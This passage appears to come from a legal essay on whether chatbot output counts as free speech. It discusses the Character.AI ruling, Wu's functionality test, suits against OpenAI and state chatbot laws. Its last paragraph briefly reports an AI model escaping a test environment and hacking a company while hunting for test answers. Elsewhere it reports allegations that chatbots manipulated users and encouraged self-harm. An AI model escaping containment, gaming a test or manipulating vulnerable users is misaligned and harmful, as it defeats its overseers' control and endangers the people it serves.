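Conway dismissed only one claim against the remaining defendants, the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the company's conduct was directed at Sewell, not at his mother, who was not present. Conway also dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, because Garcia no longer wanted to sue it. The founders had argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, and she let them raise that objection again after Garcia had gathered evidence.

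### Reports, criticism and settlement

Conway declined to rule for the company on a motion to dismiss, and the company could have raised its free speech defense again once there was evidence. She did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected, and because hers was a trial court, such a holding would not have bound other courts. Many reports made the ruling sound more final than it was. Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025) reported that the company "cannot use a free speech defense". The law firm Akin Gump gave its summary a similar headline, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law review essay, accurately describes her refusal as tied to the stage of the case and not a holding.

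The ruling still let Garcia's lawyers demand documents and question the founders under oath. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), her lawyers praised Conway for reaching what they considered the core issue, whether the model behind the chatbots is a defective product. They write on their case page that the court "rejected" the company's First Amendment argument. The court did reject it in ruling on the motion, but the First Amendment question remained open.

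Goldman called the doubt about "words strung together" plainly wrong, because speech means stringing words together. For Goldman, the only real question is who the speaker is. This is too quick, because a purchase order also strings words together without raising a First Amendment question.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, made a more specific case in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). It argued that the First Amendment would cover interactive fan fiction based on *Game of Thrones*, or a conversation with an actor dressed as one of its characters, and that the chatbot offered essentially the same activity. It also objected that Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that the constitutional implications "might" differ. Both are good criticisms of the order. FIRE also argued that a chatbot could never defame anyone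 if its output were not speech. This is less convincing, because a sentence can count as a false statement in a defamation suit whether or not the First Amendment covers it.

In June 2025 the company asked Conway to let it appeal the ruling to the 11th Circuit immediately, since a defendant usually has to wait until a case ends. FIRE, CDT, EFF and two industry groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, supported the request. FIRE warned that early rulings about a new technology can become the default, citing a 1997 decision on the immunity of online services that hundreds of courts later followed. Garcia's case was still before Conway in September 2025, with the two sides disputing whether Shazeer could be sued in Florida. They settled in January 2026, before any court had finally decided whether the chatbot's output was speech.

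### How the order compares with Wu's test

Conway did not cite Wu, and neither did FIRE, CDT or EFF. Garcia's lawyers relied on the case of Blackie the cat, and Conway cited it in a footnote to say that a chatbot is not a "person". Their use of the case is not evidence of Wu's influence, because the 11th Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in Florida and lawyers there had good reason to find it on their own. The similarities between the order and Wu's theory are therefore best treated as parallels.

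Conway's ruling most clearly resembles Wu's approach in its method. She treated coverage as a separate question that the company had to answer before it could claim First Amendment protection, and she refused to settle that question by analogy. Wu responded in much the same way when Google compared its search engine to a newspaper.

Conway, however, asked whether the output was expressive, and she relied on Barrett's concurrence to tie expression to human choice. She did not ask what the output was for, which is the main question in Wu's 2013 test. Her approach is closer to his 2012 op-ed, in which he argued against full protection for "nonhuman or automated choices".

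Conway's product ruling seems closer to Wu's theory because it separates a working device from the ideas it carries. It allows a product claim over the app's design but not over ideas or expressions in the app, whereas in the aeronautical chart cases the defect was the information itself. Wu's theory would also remove the First Amendment obstacle to a suit over the app's words, if they were functional.

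### A companion persona under Wu's test

It is hard to say whether a companion chatbot's words are functional. The Daenerys Targaryen persona that Sewell talked to looks like fiction, since the character comes from novels and a television series and has a personality and a history. Wu counts video games as speech products, so a scripted Daenerys in a game would easily count as speech.

But people also use personas to get something done. CDT and EFF imagine a distraught *Star Trek* fan who asks a chatbot to comfort them as Commander Spock. Sewell also talked to a Character presented as a licensed therapist, which is closer to Wu's example of a doctor's diagnosis. One could see companionship as a service and the persona as a tool for delivering it, although novels also comfort lonely people without being tools.

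Wu also suggested looking at how the designers worked. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies had built their chatbots to hook children by making them seem human and constantly validate users' emotions. If engineers chose a persona's habits to keep people online, its expression arguably had to "bend to operations", in Wu's phrase. But writers try to hold attention too. In a 2025 ruling on allegedly addictive video games, which FIRE cites, a federal judge in Illinois compared the plaintiffs' position to claiming that a ban on cliffhangers would not affect a book's content.

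Under Wu's theory, the mirroring that Garcia described would make the persona more like a tool. But the persona did more than mirror Sewell. In one exchange it asked him to stay faithful and not to "entertain the romantic or sexual interests of other women". Wu's rule favors programs that carry the programmer's opinion and try to influence users. In his example of a snobbish restaurant guide, the opinion and the attempt to influence come from the same person. Here the message could influence Sewell, but presumably nobody at the company held the view it expressed. If influence alone were enough, a manipulative companion would have a stronger claim to coverage than a passive one.

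It is also unclear who authors a Character's words. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct* quotes the company's invitation to "write your own stories", and users can create a Character by supplying a name, a description and a definition. In a September 2025 filing, Garcia's own lawyers wrote that Sewell had "created characters" that produced sexual exchanges and messages encouraging self-harm. If a Character is like a typewriter, the user is the speaker. But according to the complaint, custom Characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data, and a short description leaves the model to write almost every sentence. When someone shares a Character, its creator may never see what it tells other people. The company doesn't choose or endorse each reply.

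Wu does not say which of these features should decide the matter. Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas avoids the problem for some claims, because a court can consider missing age checks without deciding whether Daenerys's dialogue is speech. Goldman calls the distinction illusory, and this is hard to deny for the Characters' mannerisms, which Conway listed among the design choices. In the complaint, the plaintiff objected that Characters stutter, say "Uhm" and insist that they are real people, but in a novel all of this would be dialogue.

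## Lawsuits and laws after the Character.AI ruling

The settlement in Garcia's case left open whether chatbot output is speech, and plaintiffs have since brought the question to many other courts. In an August 2026 article for the Free Speech Center, Tyler Tone of FIRE cited a tracker listing nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers. One of them, over medical advice, shows how the answer could help or hurt a plaintiff.

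### A pastor's claim, with and without coverage

A Florida pastor sued OpenAI in a California state court in 2026. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often with spiritual guidance. He says the advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

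Suppose first that a court applies Wu's test and treats the advice as a tool, because it did roughly the job of a doctor's diagnosis, which Wu counts as functional. The First Amendment would then not apply, and the pastor would have an ordinary injury suit. To win on negligence, he would have to prove that OpenAI owed him a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused his injury. Under strict product liability, he would not have to prove fault, but he would still have to show that a defect in ChatGPT harmed him.

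He could still lose. In *Winter*, the mushroom-guide case, the Ninth Circuit said that product liability law "is geared to the tangible world". That is partly a point about what counts as a product, so it could defeat the claim even where the First Amendment doesn't apply. The spiritual guidance is also a problem. Religious counsel doesn't perform a task the way a chart does, and OpenAI could argue that the pastor waited because of his faith, not because of anything ChatGPT told him about his symptoms.

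A suit from October 2026 fits Wu's category better because it concerns a dosing schedule for one patient, which contains very little opinion. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that kept her alive. They call this practicing medicine without a license.

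The law professor Daniel Lyons argues in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026) that some claims could survive even if the court treats the pastor's advice as covered speech. The First Amendment doesn't protect some kinds of speech, including defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity, and a plaintiff can sue over these whether a person or a machine produced them. A law that targets a chatbot's message faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. A law that burdens speech only incidentally faces intermediate scrutiny, a milder test, and Lyons thinks well-designed rules on privacy, disclosure and age verification have a meaningful chance of passing it.

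On this view, the pastor's main claims would probably fail, because a jury could not find the advice defective without judging its content. Lyons reasons this way about Garcia's suit and would apply strict scrutiny even to its design claims, because the alleged harm came "entirely from what the chatbot said".

The pastor could still sue OpenAI for advertising ChatGPT as a reliable source of medical advice or for misusing his health data, if it had done either. A negligence claim would be less certain. Courts have refused to make publishers check the accuracy of their books, but they do impose a duty of care on someone like a psychiatrist, who has a special relationship with the listener. The pastor would therefore have to show that his conversations with ChatGPT resembled treatment.

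Tone compares a chatbot's advice to a stranger's and cites *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), in which a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a trench full of water, where he drowned. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the operator was not liable for the taunts, because a mentally competent adult could ignore them. The comparison fits medical questions poorly. People ask about symptoms because they can't judge the danger themselves, whereas the visitor could see the water.

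Lyons's argument for strict scrutiny is also too broad. It relies on *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), which protected people who picketed a military funeral with hateful signs, but the Supreme Court stressed that they were addressing public issues in a public place. If every legal claim that depends on the content of words faced strict scrutiny, a patient's suit over a doctor's spoken misdiagnosis would too, and courts don't apply strict scrutiny to malpractice suits.

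Lyons considers and rejects another approach, from *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. The court held that computer code was speech but applied only intermediate scrutiny to a law against breaking DVD copy protection, because the law targeted what the code did. This is close to Wu's idea of function, except that in *Corley* function lowers protection instead of removing coverage. A judge who followed *Corley* could accept that ChatGPT's advice is speech and still let the pastor's negligence claim go forward.

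### Defamation and *Walters v. OpenAI*

One court has already decided a chatbot case much as it would have decided one about a newspaper. In May 2023 ChatGPT gave Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, a false account that named the radio host Mark Walters as an embezzler. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia in what AEI describes as the first defamation case against an AI developer over "hallucinated" output. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, two days before Conway's order in Garcia's case.

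*The Listener's First Amendment* gives three grounds for Cason's ruling: the statement had no defamatory meaning, Walters could not show negligence or actual malice, and he could not recover damages. Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is, and the First Amendment requires public figures like Walters to prove it. Cason therefore applied a free-speech rule to chatbot output, while Conway wanted Character.AI to explain first why its output was speech.

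The difference probably didn't affect who won. If Cason had treated the output as functional, the constitutional rule about malice would not have applied, but she found that Walters couldn't prove even negligence, and her other two grounds come from ordinary defamation law. The case supports Volokh's view in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) that AI output can have broad protection and still be subject to defamation law. According to AEI's commentary, the ruling also encourages OpenAI to keep warning users about errors and to try to reduce them.

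### Where the question stands in court

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best known of the ChatGPT suits. Adam Raine, a California high school student, died by suicide at 16, and in August 2025 his parents sued for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Conway's line between an app and its ideas is hard to apply to this claim, because the design choice at issue is which words to block.

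OpenAI answered that November. It said that ChatGPT had not caused Raine's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that the claims would restrain protected speech.

The San Francisco court has not addressed that defense in any reported ruling. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that Judge Stephen Murphy approved joint handling of a dozen suits in February 2026 and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. His order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes *Raine*. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that the number of suits had grown to about two dozen by July and that lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more.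 The families were still litigating there on December 1, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described a suit by a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son had died.

A few judges have issued orders in related cases without deciding the speech question. In April 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to pause a suit in favor of a state case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that both suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself.

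On the same day, a state judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended. His ex-girlfriend had said that he used ChatGPT to harass her and that it fed his delusions about her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Under Wu's theory, the man would have a stronger objection than OpenAI, because he lost a means of writing and receiving information.

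A widow is suing OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit. It argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow replied in October 2026 that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct.

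Whether the First Amendment covers the chatbot's output may matter less in this case than what OpenAI knew. Wu's theory would treat practical help with an attack as functional. But even courts that fully accept a free-speech defense limit it, and Tone notes that one court let a suit proceed over a detailed manual for contract killers. The publisher knew what the book was for, whereas OpenAI says it knew nothing about the gunman's intentions. If the judge agrees that it therefore owed no duty, the case could end without a ruling on the First Amendment.

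In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its Attorney General relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Calvert (2026) predicted in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* that the complaint would serve as a "playbook" for other plaintiffs. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight more states sued on October 14. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and they overlap enough with Florida's that nine state courts may consider many of the same claims.

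The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. They also say it collected children's data without proper consent. A court can decide both accusations without deciding whether ChatGPT's output is speech. The safety claims are speech under any theory because people at OpenAI chose them, but the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The states will still need ChatGPT's replies as evidence that it was dangerous. They also argue that OpenAI meant ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion to make users dependent. It is harder for a court to decide that claim without asking whether the First Amendment covers ChatGPT's output.

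An August 2026 ruling on social media feeds could help them with that argument. California's SB 976 forbids platforms from showing children personalized feeds without a parent's consent, and by default limits children to an hour of those feeds a day. Judge Edward Davila, of the federal court in San Jose, refused a request from Meta, YouTube and TikTok to block the law while their challenge continued. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) quotes his finding that the companies had failed to show "at this stage" that their feeds were expressive.

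On this reasoning, a platform makes an editorial choice when it removes posts under its own standards, but not when it predicts what a user will watch. The companies said a feed conveys the message "We think you will be interested in this content." Davila answered, in a passage quoted by EPIC, that this is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests." Wu gave nearly the same reason in 2013 for treating some recommendation programs as tools.

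Techdirt's Mike Masnick objects that the ruling relies on a question that Justice Barrett raised in *Moody* but never answered. The objection is fair, and the ruling is also preliminary. Feeds also differ from chatbots because every post in a feed has an author, who keeps their rights even if the ranking is not speech, while a chatbot's reply may have no other author to protect. Davila's reasoning would extend most naturally to a chatbot that tells users what they already believe.

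### Laws sorted by motive

For legislation, Wu's theory also asks whether the government has a censorial motive.

New York and California have companion chatbot laws whose safety purpose is fairly clear. New York's requires companies to have a way to detect talk of self-harm, direct users to crisis services, and remind them that the chatbot is not human. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, imposes similar duties. If a companion chatbot is a tool, these rules raise no First Amendment question under Wu's test, just as a required warning label on a ladder raises none. If its dialogue counts as a speech product, a court would have to review the rules under the First Amendment, and by Lyons's reasoning the disclosure duties would have a good chance of surviving.

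FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target* argues that chatbot rules burden the speech of both the developers who design the software and the users who choose what to write to it. It notes that courts have blocked similar social media laws. While SB 243 was still a bill, FIRE complained that it targeted "rewarding" features without defining them, which would leave developers guessing what to censor.

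FIRE's objections are strongest against another New York bill, S 5668, which would make all users verify their age, lock some companion chatbots for 24 hours after a user mentions self-harm, and fine companies when a "misleading" or "harmful" reply leads to injury. Unlike a crisis-line requirement, which doesn't restrict the rest of the conversation, a fine for misleading replies gives officials the power to decide what is true. If they used that power against unpopular claims about vaccines or elections, their motive would start to look like censorship.

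Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) is challenging a Minnesota law on "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a real person into a fake nude. Under Wu's test, such an app would probably count as a tool, because it does one job on command and doesn't convey its maker's ideas. The purpose of protecting people from fake sexual images of themselves is also not censorial.

The app's users raise a harder question, because they may be the speakers, as the owner of a typewriter is. Opponents can argue that the law singles out images by their content. Lyons expects courts to strike down limits on chatbot pornography that is not legally obscene. He notes that current doctrine protects even computer-generated child pornography if it isn't obscene, and he thinks the Supreme Court should reconsider that doctrine. But an image that makes a real, identifiable woman appear naked injures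 her in a way that an image of an invented figure does not, so a court could uphold a narrow law without approving a general ban on pornography.

xAI's other suit concerns a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems used in areas such as hiring, housing and health care. The law requires developers and the businesses that use these systems to assess them for bias and to tell people about their use. xAI argues that this would force it to change what its chatbot Grok says about racial justice, and so compel it to adopt the state's ideology. In April 2026 a federal magistrate judge temporarily stopped Colorado from enforcing the law.

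Under Wu's test, the outcome of this dispute would depend on how the program is used. A program that scores job applicants is performing a task, and a state that forbids it to reject people because of their race is regulating hiring. But under Wu's rule about motive, the First Amendment would apply to an order to change Grok's answers to political questions, even if nobody at xAI had chosen those answers. Retraining a model to score applicants differently might also change its political answers, but Wu's theory is concerned with the government's purpose, so that side effect alone would not make the law censorship.

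The federal government has been more open about wanting to influence a model's views. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid. One supporter of First Amendment protection for chatbot output told Bloomberg Government that without such protection the government could require chatbots to recognize only two genders. The order does much less than that, because it governs only what agencies buy. Its defenders can say that it abridges nobody's speech, since a company can still sell a different model to everyone else. That defense would fail if officials used contracts to pressure a company into changing the version the public uses.

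### The charge that companies want it both ways

In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (2026), the political scientist Allison Stanger and the security expert Bruce Schneier accuse AI companies of claiming that their models' output is speech when a state regulates it and disowning it when someone sues. They point to OpenAI's answer in *Raine*, which invoked the First Amendment and also said that ChatGPT comes "as is", with no promise of accuracy. xAI told the Colorado court that every choice in building Grok was expressive, but when Grok praised Hitler in 2025, the company blamed a code update that it said was independent of the model. Google has told American courts that its search results are its own opinion, but when a Minnesota company sued it over an AI summary, Google said the system had only summarized the web.

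Some of these examples are more damaging than others. OpenAI's two positions are compatible, since a newspaper can say both that an article is protected speech and that it injured nobody. A company can also defend its users' right to read something without claiming to have written it, as Character.AI did. xAI's positions are much harder to reconcile, because somebody at the company wrote the update. Google's positions also conflict, unless it can explain why ranking pages expresses an opinion and summarizing them does not.

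Stanger and Schneier want Congress to make companies liable for whatever their automated systems produce, unless a person adopts the output as their own. Wu also considers adoption, but their rule is broader than his test because it would treat a chatbot's essay on immigration as a product if no person had chosen its words. They cite a provisional order from a Munich court in May 2026, which held Google responsible for an AI summary that falsely accused two publishers of running scams.

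Tone replies that liability this broad would change what people can ask. A newspaper can read every sentence before printing it, but a developer can't check every answer, so it would protect itself by blocking whole subjects, starting with practical questions whose answers can hurt someone, such as which chemicals are safe for cleaning a bathroom. This is a serious problem, and Stanger and Schneier do not say how their rule would avoid it. But the objection is about how much liability there should be. Carmakers can't foresee every accident either, and the law holds them responsible for defects without driving them out of business.

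The two sides agree about AI agents that break into computers. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to the test. Stanger and Schneier say that nothing in those actions counts as speech, and Tone accepts that ordinary injury law can deal with them. When a model both chats and acts, Tone says courts should ask whether the claim is about the system's words or its actions.
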